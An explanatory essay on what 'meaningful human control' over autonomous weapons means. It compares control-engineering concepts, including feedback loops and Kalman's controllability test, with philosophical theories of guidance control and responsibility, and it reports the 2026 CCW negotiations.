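# Engineering control and moral control over lethal weapons

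## Two meanings of control in the debate over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack a target without further action by a human operator. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and nearly all of them accept that humans must keep control over the use of lethal force. They agree much less about what control is. Two disciplines have developed accounts of it. Control engineers call a system controlled when its controller can steer its state, infer that state from measurements and correct errors by feedback. Philosophers of responsibility call an act controlled when it responds to the reasons and knowledge of someone whom others can rightly hold responsible for it. The central phrase in the diplomatic debate, "meaningful human control", means that humans, not machines, must remain in control of, and responsible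 for, decisions to use lethal force. People who use the phrase draw on both accounts, often in the same sentence.

### One attack, two descriptions

In an imaginary case, an army captain wants the enemy's air-defence radars out of action before her side's helicopters fly. Her unit launches a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target. The captain has told the unit to search a square ten kilometres on each side for any radar that gives off a certain kind of signal. An operator at a console supervises the flight and can abort the attack until the last few seconds. After forty minutes the drone detects a matching signal, dives, and destroys a radar truck, killing three soldiers.

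An engineer would say the drone was under control from launch to impact. The console sent it a flight path, which the autopilot turned into movements of the control surfaces. Satellite positioning and motion sensors reported the drone's position many times a second. When a crosswind pushed it twenty metres off course, the autopilot measured the gap and closed it. In the dive, the seeker measured the angle between the drone's heading and the source of the signal, and the autopilot kept steering to bring that angle towards zero. The abort link stayed open throughout, with a delay of half a second, and the drone struck within a metre of its aim point.

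A moral philosopher would ask about the people involved. The captain knew from the previous day's reports that radars were working somewhere in the square, but nothing about this truck. The operator saw a map symbol labelled "radar", but no picture of the truck or anyone near it. Suppose the crew had decided to surrender that morning and had hung a white sheet from the mast while the radar was still running. The law of war forbids attacks on people who have surrendered, and the captain would have called off the attack if she had known. The drone would still have dived, because the signal was the only fact about the truck that affected the drone's behaviour. The actual target was lawful, but the drone hit it because a signal matched a stored pattern, which is only loosely connected with the reasons that made the attack permissible.

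A person can also have moral control over a strike without engineering control over the weapon. Suppose an artillery officer who has watched a bunker for two days fires an unguided shell at it. Once the shell leaves the barrel, nobody can steer it, no sensor reports on its flight, and nothing corrects its errors. By the engineer's standard, she has no control over the shell in flight. But she knows what she is shooting at and why, and few people would hesitate to attribute the strike to her.

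### Which weapons count as autonomous

The nearest thing to an official definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, where state delegations have worked on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. The group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons and technological components, and can identify, select and engage (attack) a target, with lethal effect, without intervention by the person operating it. The description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack fix the specific target and the moment of attack. The same three verbs appear in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025. The United States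 Department of Defense's definition is also based on the absence of an operator's intervention, and its 2023 directive, as Sari (2026) points out, defines an operator as a person.

Before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how he understood the wording. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to define it by its purpose or primary function. He also said that in the exclusion, a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

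By that reading, the captain's drone is an autonomous weapon whether or not it has an abort button, because she named a class of target and the drone's software picked the truck. If she had found this truck in a photograph and ordered a strike on it at six o'clock, the attack would have fallen outside the definition, even with the same airframe, seeker and autopilot. The parts of the definition are in slight tension here, because one concerns what the hardware can do and the other concerns what people decided beforehand.

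The number of such weapons in use is disputed. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### The parts of a control loop

Engineers describe control with a few terms, which a heated room can illustrate. The room and its radiator are the controlled system. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will behave. In this example, those quantities are the temperatures of the air, the walls and the radiator. The input is the controller's action on the system, which is to open or close the valve. The output is what sensors measure of the state, here the thermometer reading. The thermostat is the controller. It compares the reading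 with a reference value, such as twenty degrees, and opens the valve if the room is too cold. Feedback is this use of a measured result to correct the next input. A heating timer that runs the radiator from six to eight every morning, whatever the weather, has no feedback. Engineers call this open-loop control.

The output usually contains much less information than the state. A wall thermometer does not measure the radiator's temperature, so a simple thermostat may shut the valve too late and overheat the room. With a weapon, the gap can be far wider. The drone's state includes its position, speed, orientation and remaining fuel, and an engineer who models the whole engagement will add the target's position. Neither the state nor the output includes whether the crew has surrendered unless somebody adds it. The loop corrects error, which is the difference between the output and the reference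 value. A fact that nobody has modelled and no sensor detects therefore produces no error, however much it matters.

Most real systems contain loops inside loops. On the drone, an inner loop moves the control surfaces until the drone points in the right direction. A guidance loop around it calculates that direction from the angle to the signal. A slower loop around both includes people. The operator watches the display and may send an abort order, and the captain reads the results and plans the next launch. Each loop gets its reference value from the one outside it. The autopilot holds whatever heading the guidance loop passes down, and the guidance loop steers at whatever matches the type the captain chose. None of this machinery checks whether the reference value is worth pursuing, just as a thermostat doesn't check whether thirty-five degrees is too hot for a nursery.

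The military shorthand about humans and loops comes from this picture. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for approval before each attack, and "on the loop", as the captain's operator was, if it goes ahead unless someone stops it. A person is "out of the loop" if nobody can approve or stop the attack.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. The British government had said that its weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 replied that this assurance meant little until ministers explained what the control consisted of, and it asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack. The timing helped, because the phrase had a forum almost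 at once. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW states held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts.

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was there because it is easy to have a human present without giving that person real control. Article 36 argued in its papers that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer gives the signal, with no grasp of the situation, does not meaningfully control the attack. In control engineering terms, a piece of wire could replace an operator who approves every recommendation, and the loop would behave exactly as before. The same is true of a supervisor who has a veto but too little time or information to use it. By 2016 Article 36 was also asking for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the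 user about the weapon and its surroundings, the chance to intervene in time, and accountability. Most of these requirements could go straight into an engineering specification, but accountability could not, or at least not in the same way, because it concerns what people may fairly demand of one another after a death.

Article 36 intended "meaningful" as a word for governments to define, and they have been slow to do so. The United States has kept to its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still used the older phrase in November 2026, in the headline of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts' September report asks for control and human judgment in wording that every delegation could sign, but the delegations soon gave different accounts of what they had agreed to. Turkey, Russia and Austria could all use the word "control"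 because nobody had defined what would count as losing it. Turkey told the group that the report's words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting days later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records, Russia called human control important for compliance with the law of war but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and asked for a treaty.

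### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The CCW's 128 member states, which decide by consensus, told its expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the resulting rules could be binding or optional. Under the final document, which 日本時事新聞 covered in detail, the group will meet for ten days a year from March 2027 and will recommend in its 2028 report whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The 2023 mandate, reprinted in a conference paper by the United Nations (2025), had asked only for "elements" of an instrument. The conference did not accept a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to negotiate a protocol within a year, nor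 a milder version with a 2028 deadline, although campaigners counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States had proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, and Russia had held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, who supports a treaty, gives the fullest account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes that Russia reportedly refused both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both had been removed from the text by half past three in the morning. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with Russia, the United States, Israel,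 North Korea and Belarus against and nine states abstaining.

### What a controlled weapon would prove

The quarrel over mandates reflects a disagreement about whether better engineering could ever answer the ethical objection to autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the conference, the United States argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the ethical concern about an algorithm determining life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

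These positions are compatible, since the captain's drone could kill fewer bystanders than a tired gun crew even if nobody properly decided on the deaths it caused. Each position has a gap, though. The American argument depends on proper use, but what proper use requires of the people involved is disputed. Hinds needs to explain why the algorithm, rather than the captain who chose the area and the target type, counts as having determined the killing, because people often delegate the details of their actions to machines and the actions are still theirs.

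Responsibility raises a similar difficulty. The expert group agreed that responsibility for using these weapons cannot pass to a machine, and Hinds likewise insists that the commander stays accountable. A legal rule can assign responsibility that way, but in a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots (2026) maintained that responsibility is only meaningful where there is meaningful human control. The case of the surrendering crew shows why one might think so. If the captain had no means of learning about the white sheet and no chance to act on it, a rule that makes her answer for the deaths does not show that she controlled what happened. Philosophers call the relevant kind of control "guidance control" and have a developed theory of what it requires.

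Control in either sense also does not guarantee decent conduct. NPR cites a UN figure that drones have caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and humans still direct those drones from a distance. A commander who deliberately kills civilians with an accurate weapon and a clear view of them has full control over the attack and is fully responsible for it.

Engineers call a weapon controllable if its inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time, and observable if its state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs over time. They also use feedback to keep its errors small. A weapon can pass every such test and still kill in ways that don't answer to human values. The captain's drone, for example, could pass and still dive on men who had surrendered. But engineering properties can matter morally. Without an abort link, an operator who sees the white sheet on a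 camera can't do anything about it, and without the camera, the operator has no reason to try. The artillery officer needed neither once she had fired, because she had checked the target beforehand and the bunker was not going to change in the twenty seconds of the shell's flight. How much an engineering property matters morally seems to depend on what people knew before launch and what can still change after it.

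## Moral control as responsiveness to reasons

Guidance control is the kind of control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it, according to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* sets out the theory for ordinary human action. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) used it to work out what "meaningful human control" over an autonomous weapon would have to consist of.

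An engineer judges control by what a controller can do to a system, whereas Fischer and Ravizza judge it by whether the process that produced an action would have produced a different one if there had been good reason for it. On their account, as Todd and Tognazzini (2008) state it in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, a person has guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains that by "mechanism" he means roughly the "way" in which an action comes about. Ordinary deliberation is one way, and a surgeon's electrode stimulating the brain is another.

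To test whether a mechanism is responsive to reasons, one imagines the same mechanism facing different reasons. What would have happened matters only as evidence about the process that actually operated, and Fischer holds, against many other philosophers, that people can be responsible even if they could not have done otherwise. Engineers describe a thermostat in a similar way. On a mild day the valve stays shut, but the thermostat would open it if the room got colder.

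Fischer holds that responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. A host who pours a guest a drink has guidance control of the pouring, but she is blameless if she had no idea that the bottle contained poison.

### How responsive is responsive enough?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes two extremes that Fischer and Ravizza chose the word "moderately" to avoid. If responsibility required a mechanism that led to the right action whenever there was sufficient reason for that action, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible. If it required only that the mechanism respond to one reason in one imaginable situation, people whose reactions make no sense would count as responsible.

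Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The reasons a person would recognise must include some moral ones and must form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the need for a pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would presumably see a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy, but if she would not see $6 million as a reason too, something is wrong with the way she decides. As a test, Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable third party who interviews her about what she would count as a reason. Recognising more reasons doesn't help if they are all strange. Michael McKenna gives the example of a woman who would refuse to help a man only if he wore a Yankees cap, had just sung a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

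The standard for acting on reasons is much lower. It requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza defend this standard by claiming that the capacity to react is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to all of them. In the encyclopedia's example, Matilda is enjoying a waltz but would stop for $1,000 or more, so her mechanism can turn reasons into action. Then she hears that her mother is badly hurt, admits that she ought to go, and carries on dancing. We can blame her because she saw the reason and had the capacity to act on it.

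### Causal control without rational control

Fischer and Ravizza's list of excuses includes potent drugs taken through no fault of one's own, brain damage, phobias, addiction, coercive threats and direct manipulation of the brain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic man who fails to go out and help someone in the street, although he could do so without serious risk. He agrees that he ought to go, but his fear makes it extremely difficult. He has causal control of what he does, since nobody is holding him back and he stays indoors because of his own mental state. He lacks rational control because the process behind his behaviour barely responds to reasons he accepts.

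The philosopher Alfred Mele cast doubt on this verdict with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years, though he would run out if the house were on fire. The low standard for acting on reasons requires only one situation in which Fred would go out, so he counts as responsible for staying in. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, admitted that the case was difficult and said he could accept a stricter standard. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", with the outermost spheres (a raging fire, for instance) too remote to establish responsibility, but left open where the borders would lie.

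Todd and Tognazzini found a gap in Fischer and Ravizza's requirement about recognising reasons. Their character Tony understands that pain is a reason not to slap Jessica or anyone else except you, and he slaps you to amuse a friend. His pattern of recognition is intelligible apart from this one exception, and Fischer and Ravizza don't demand perfection, so he seems to have guidance control. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that the exception makes his whole pattern unintelligible, then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, which is just as hard to believe. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that a person must at least have been able to recognise the reason that was actually present.

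Their conclusion matters a good deal for weapons. A targeting system might reliably hold fire for ambulances, hospitals and children but be unable to recognize a surrender. Its pattern of responses would be intelligible, and better than that of some soldiers, but it would not protect a crew that had just hung out a white sheet.

### Making the mechanism one's own

A brainwashed assassin may respond to reasons very well. He notices the guards, changes his route and waits for a clear shot. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add that the mechanism must be the agent's own, and that she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see that her choices have effects in the world, and accept that she is a fair target for other people's reactions to those effects, such as resentment or gratitude. She must also hold these beliefs because the evidence supports them. Most people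 come to take responsibility gradually, as they grow up.

A person can take responsibility even for a process that doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result is random and can't blame the coin when others complain.

The requirement to accept being a fair target has attracted the most criticism. Mele imagines Phil, an otherwise normal adult whom a philosopher has talked out of believing that anyone deserves blame. Under the theory, this change of mind means Phil is not morally responsible for what he does. That seems backwards, since people often deserve blame precisely for refusing to see themselves as the source of a harm. Fischer replied that he could drop this requirement and keep the others. Another objection is that a thorough manipulator could implant all the right beliefs along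 with the mechanism. According to the encyclopedia, Fischer accepts that some people manipulated this way are morally responsible, but denies that they are blameworthy.

### From one mind to people and machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main step is to treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on a view in the philosophy of mind that thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. The whole arrangement of people, procedures and machinery therefore has to respond to reasons, and neither the commander's mind nor the weapon's software has to do so alone.

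The tracking condition applies reasons-responsiveness to decision-making systems. Such a system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate a human being from the final effect. The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who analysed knowledge as belief that would change if the facts did. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer moves with the temperature but stays still when only the humidity changes.

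Tracking requires people's beliefs, and whatever the system represents about the world, to follow the morally relevant facts. It also requires the system's behaviour to follow the moral reasons of the people who use it. For example, the method used to check a target for children should indicate that children are present if and only if they are. If the commander then has reason to change the plan, the system must carry out the change.

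Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects. The idea of tracing comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, who was too drunk to control the car when it crashed but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand.

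It matters that one person meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they know everything they should, and they all mean well, but there is still a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is properly responsible.

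The tracing condition contains a version of the requirement that Fischer offered to give up. This version is easier to defend because it requires only that a commander be "in a position to understand", which is possible even for one who dismisses all blame, as Phil would. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if badly trained commanders don't perceive its actions as their own. In such a case, it seems fairest to trace responsibility back to whoever put an unprepared officer in charge of the weapon.

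### A strike on a building

Suppose a commander decides at nine in the morning to attack a house from which enemy officers direct artillery fire on a town. A munition will circle nearby from noon and dive when radio traffic shows that the officers are at work. Her staff have watched the house for a week and seen only soldiers. A watchman lives in the workshop next door and may die in the blast, but the commander has judged that stopping the shelling justifies this risk.

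At eleven, two families who have fled the shelling move into the ground floor. The commander's reasons are the same as they were at nine. She wants the guns to stop, but she would not kill a dozen civilians to stop them. With the families in the building, those reasons now count against the attack. For the strike to satisfy the tracking condition, the families' arrival must affect what the munition does. The munition's own camera and software might detect them, or an operator might see them on video from a surveillance drone and tell the commander, who orders an abort. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept either route. The condition fails if everything after the families' arrival happens as it would have without them.

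Now suppose that no families came, but that at one o'clock the artillery crews, thirty kilometres away, surrender. The house is unchanged and the officers are still on the radio, but the attack no longer protects the town, so the commander has lost the reason that justified the risk to the watchman. No camera pointed at the house could detect this. The munition's behaviour now has to vary with the commander's judgement, so some connection from her to it must still work at one o'clock. In a purer case, no outside fact changes, but she realises over lunch that she gave the watchman's life too little weight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of changed reasons is less clear, because it replaces the children at the target with young men carrying explosives, which again changes the facts at the target.

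The munition must also ignore facts that have no bearing on whether to attack. If one of the officers parks a red car in the yard, that shouldn't change whether the attack goes ahead. A munition that turned away from red cars might spare the families by luck, but it wouldn't be tracking their presence.

The tracking condition therefore requires three connections. What people and sensors register must vary with the relevant facts, the commander's judgement must vary with what they register, and the munition's behaviour must vary with her judgement, or with a rule she has endorsed for cases where there is no time to ask her. A strike can be accurate and lawful even if one of these connections is broken, provided nothing relevant changes between nine o'clock and the explosion. It still fails the tracking condition, which concerns what would have happened if something had changed.

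A less sophisticated weapon can meet the condition in simpler circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the civilian example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. The commander could likewise target an isolated bunker that no family would move into, or launch the weapon only minutes before the attack.

### Whose reasons count?

The definition requires the reasons to be human, but they need not be the operator's or even the commander's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers, and say that a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules, but possibly not one driver's peculiar reading of them. Similarly, a munition might not carry out a strike that its commander wants, because legislators have accepted the law of war and engineers have built some of its limits into the software. Santoni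 de Sio and van den Hoven admit that choosing the relevant people and reasons is itself a moral decision. Two governments could agree on the exact wording of the tracking condition but disagree about whether a particular weapon satisfies it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to make that decision explicitly and in advance. They propose a "moral operational design domain", which describes the situations in which a system ought to operate as well as those in which it can. For a munition, this description might rule out inhabited towns, even if the seeker works well there. Engineers would know from it what to build, and commanders what to avoid, though someone would still have to decide what it includes.

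Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also concede that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. They imagine a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it anyway, for military advantage. The weapon doesn't respond to important moral reasons, but it does respond to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield that she cares about, and the attack is plainly her doing. They conclude that both tracking and tracing are satisfied and that she is culpable. Any other conclusion would be perverse, because it would let commanders escape blame by knowingly using such weapons.

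### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

The concession raises a problem about what "reasons" means. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes a motivating reason, the belief and desire on which someone acts, from a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. When the commander wrongly believes that a school is an enemy headquarters, a munition that tracks the commander's motivating reasons will hit the school. The munition would have to spare the school to track the commander's normative reasons.

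Researchers who apply the tracking condition tend to write about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues this is a mistake, because the condition's appeal comes from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. A drug addict acts on her motivating reasons every day, because she wants the drug and knows how to get it. But she lacks control because she can't respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping.

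His argument is persuasive, but it seems to undermine the concession about bad goals. In the unlawful attack, the weapon does not respond to the normative reasons against attacking. If that puts it outside meaningful human control, it is harder to explain why the commander is culpable. Matilda suggests a solution. Guidance control requires a capacity to respond to reasons, and people can have that capacity without using it. The commander could have recognised the reasons against the attack, and if she had acted on them, she would not have used the weapon. The commander and weapon together were therefore responsive in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, even though the weapon alone was not.

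Veluwenkamp's other objection concerns theories on which reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is tied to me, but if I should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, everyone has the same reason to bring that happiness about. Classical utilitarianism recognises only agent-neutral reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that an account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm. The account's defenders say that tracking helps by showing whose reasons the system responds to. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, no set of reasons belongs to the commander rather than the programmer, so tracking can't pick out either of them. The account, as its defenders present it, therefore conflicts with utilitarianism and several related theories.

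He sees three possible responses. Defenders could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to one side of a disputed question in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Or they could use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility, which he finds most plausible.

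This last response requires fairly little change to the 2018 account, because tracing was already the condition that led back to a person, and the statements Veluwenkamp quotes about tracking come from later work on vehicles. But it has the odd consequence that a weapon that always did what the normative reasons favoured would satisfy the tracking condition even if no human judgement ever affected what it did. Only the tracing condition would then require anybody to be involved, and it requires understanding rather than a decision. That is unlikely to satisfy people who object to machines deciding whom to kill.

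Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that systems should always track normative reasons. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble his child's college fund. There are strong reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Yet it seems right for a car to refuse when its owner wants to flatten a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. So there is sometimes a case for following people's actual reasons, even bad ones, and an account of tracking needs a way to determine when. Armies face a version of this problem with orders that are lawful but foolish. A munition that overrode such an order because its software had calculated better reasons might save lives, but it would be odd to describe that as human control.

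### When reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle what to do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they are not exactly equal in the way two identical banknotes are. In his military example, an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions could negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. There may be no single best answer for more information or computing power to reveal.

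If that is right, a system can't simply register the reasons, weigh them and do what they favour. Kozlovski argues that neither restricting the system to normative reasons nor defining a moral operational design domain solves the problem, and that a proposal to rank reasons from near to distant assumes a common measure that may not exist. Tracing also becomes harder. An officer who adopts a machine's recommendation may be able to check that it rests on no bad reason, which might be enough to hold her accountable. But she will find it harder to explain why the machine recommended this option over another that was just as reasonable, or to see the choice as an expression of her own values. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research, but he discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's suggestion that people in this position can commit themselves to an option and thereby give themselves a reason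 to prefer it.

The objection is weaker against a minimal reading of the tracking condition. Many of the reasons that matter most in an attack rule out some options without ranking the rest. The families in the house, for example, rule out the strike without any delicate comparison. A munition could track reasons of this kind and leave the choice among permissible attacks to a person. But if the software also makes that choice, say between two equally lawful targets with different people inside, Kozlovski's point applies fully, because the reasons permit either attack and no person chooses between them.

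### Where the mechanism begins and ends

Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires them to say when the same mechanism is operating, and critics doubt that they can. They discuss Brown, who is addicted to a pleasurable drug called Plezu and can resist it only when an unusually strong reason gives him extra energy or focus. They say that a different mechanism operates when he resists. The encyclopedia's objection is that nothing seems to rule out a simpler description, in which a single mechanism reacts only to strong reasons. If Fischer and Ravizza accepted that description, they would have to give up their claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason.

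The philosopher Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as he actually was at the time, was responsive to reasons. Fischer was open to this idea but suspected that the difficulty would return, because one would need to say what belongs to "the agent as he actually was". Like Ginet's proposal, *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023), a discussion of David Brink's work, treats responsiveness as a property of whole agents. Ishtiyaque Haji proposed identifying the mechanism by the desire behind the action, the source of that desire's strength, and the person's scheme of values.

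None of these repairs applies easily to a weapon, because a munition, an operator and a commander don't make up one whole agent and have no single desire. Whether a weapon system responds to reasons also depends partly on what we count as part of it. The munition in the example may be unable to detect the families, while the munition together with a surveillance drone, an attentive operator and an abort link can respond to them. If the enemy jams the link at noon, Fischer and Ravizza would hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated, which from then on no longer included the operator. Someone defending the strike could instead describe the mechanism as a munition with a link that usually works, which would be responsive on most days. The theory doesn't clearly exclude this description, but there is a good practical reason to reject it, since the families were in danger from the system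 as it was that afternoon.

It is still doubtful whether a machine's responsiveness can ever count as a person's own. If the software detects the families and diverts the munition, the software has responded, and the commander may have been unaware of it. The coin toss partly resolves this doubt, because people can take responsibility for a process outside their heads. But a person who tosses a coin knows everything that matters about coins, and few commanders know as much about a classifier trained on millions of images.

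Kozlovski retells a case from Kevin Baum and colleagues in which this difference is decisive. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited computer system. The system doesn't explain its recommendations, and Herbert doesn't know that it is biased against Black women. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination, because he could not know he was discriminating. Kozlovski adds that Herbert can't answer for the decision either, since he can only pass on the system's recommendation. One remedy is to build systems that explain their recommendations, although Santoni de Sio has since written that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing such gaps in responsibility.

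Fischer and Ravizza's demand for evidence may be more useful here than a demand for explanations. If the commander accepts responsibility for the munition after reading and understanding the results of honest trials in similar towns, she has made its responses her own in something like their sense, even if she can't explain how the classifier works. If the manufacturer secretly set the number of civilians at which the munition turns away, it responds to the manufacturer's reasons, and her position is closer to that of someone who has been manipulated. If she relied on a sales brochure, her belief that she controls the weapon has the wrong sort of basis, even if she signed a form accepting responsibility. She may still be to blame for the deaths, like the drunk driver, if she could have asked for the trials and didn't.

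## Controllability and the power to steer an outcome

A commander who changes her mind about an attack can stop it only if her actions can still affect the weapon. Engineers can check whether they can with a test that the mathematician and engineer Rudolf Kalman devised in 1960, when he gave controllability an exact definition.

### Kalman's definition

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman wanted to find laws of control that hold regardless of the particular machine, as Claude Shannon had done for communication. He asked which intrinsic properties characterise a given system "as far as control is concerned". He called a state controllable if some input signal can bring the system from that state to a chosen resting state, labelled zero, in finite time. If every state is controllable, the system is "completely controllable".

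Gilbert (1963) quotes the definition in its more familiar form, in which some control action can take the system from any initial state to any desired state. The two forms are equivalent for the systems in this section. Both require only that a suitable input exists, even if nobody knows which input it is or wants to use it.

### The rank test

Suppose that time passes in equal steps, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A linear system with one input then follows the rule

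x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a column of n numbers, and u(k) is the input at that step, a single number. The matrix A, a square table of numbers, describes how the state changes without any input. B is a column of n numbers that describes how strongly the input affects each part of the state.

A push at step 0 changes the next state by some multiple of B. One step later, the system's own motion turns that change into a multiple of AB, and a new push can add another multiple of B. Over n steps, the operator can move the state along the directions B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. If none of these n columns is a combination of the others, inputs can take the state anywhere. A matrix's rank is its number of independent columns, so this condition requires the matrix [B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B] to have rank n. The textbook page *Classical controllability* calls this the Kalman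 rank condition.

Kalman proved that once one column is a combination of the earlier ones, all later columns are too, so a system that fails the test remains uncontrollable even with more time. He wrote the test with inverse powers of A, but the result is the same if A has an inverse, as it does in the example below.

### A drone and the person at the target

Let an operator guide a drone towards a person. To keep the arithmetic short, count only sideways movement. The position p is the drone's sideways distance from its aim point in metres, the velocity v is its sideways speed in metres per second, and the input u is the change in speed that the operator commands during one second. The third state variable, s, is the status of the person at the target, with 1 for a fighter and 0 for someone who has surrendered or never fought. The rules are

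p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)

s(k+1) = s(k)

The rows of A are therefore (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). B is the column (0, 1, 0), because the input acts directly only on speed. The other two columns of the controllability matrix are AB and A²B.

| | B | AB | A²B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position p | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Velocity v | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Status s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A²B is twice AB minus B, so the rank of the controllability matrix is 2, not 3. The operator can bring the drone to any position and velocity. To move it 50 metres to the side with no sideways drift, for example, she commands +50 and then −50, which takes two seconds. But the bottom row of the matrix is all zeros, so no sequence of commands can change whether a man is a fighter or has surrendered.

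The missing rank corresponds to the part of the engagement that the operator can't steer and so has to respond to. It isn't a defect in the drone, because nobody would want an operator to have that power. The result depends on which variables the modeller includes in the state. An engineer who left out s would have two state variables and a rank of 2, and could truthfully report that the drone was completely controllable.

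The rule s(k+1) = s(k) is also too simple, because people surrender or walk into the area for reasons of their own. Engineers would treat this as a disturbance, an input from outside the controller, and Gilbert leaves disturbances out of his study. Adding a disturbance to the third rule would make s vary without giving the operator any power over it. A loudspeaker might give her some power over s if people who heard a warning took cover and others replaced them at the aim point, but this is probably not what a weapon designer means by steering.

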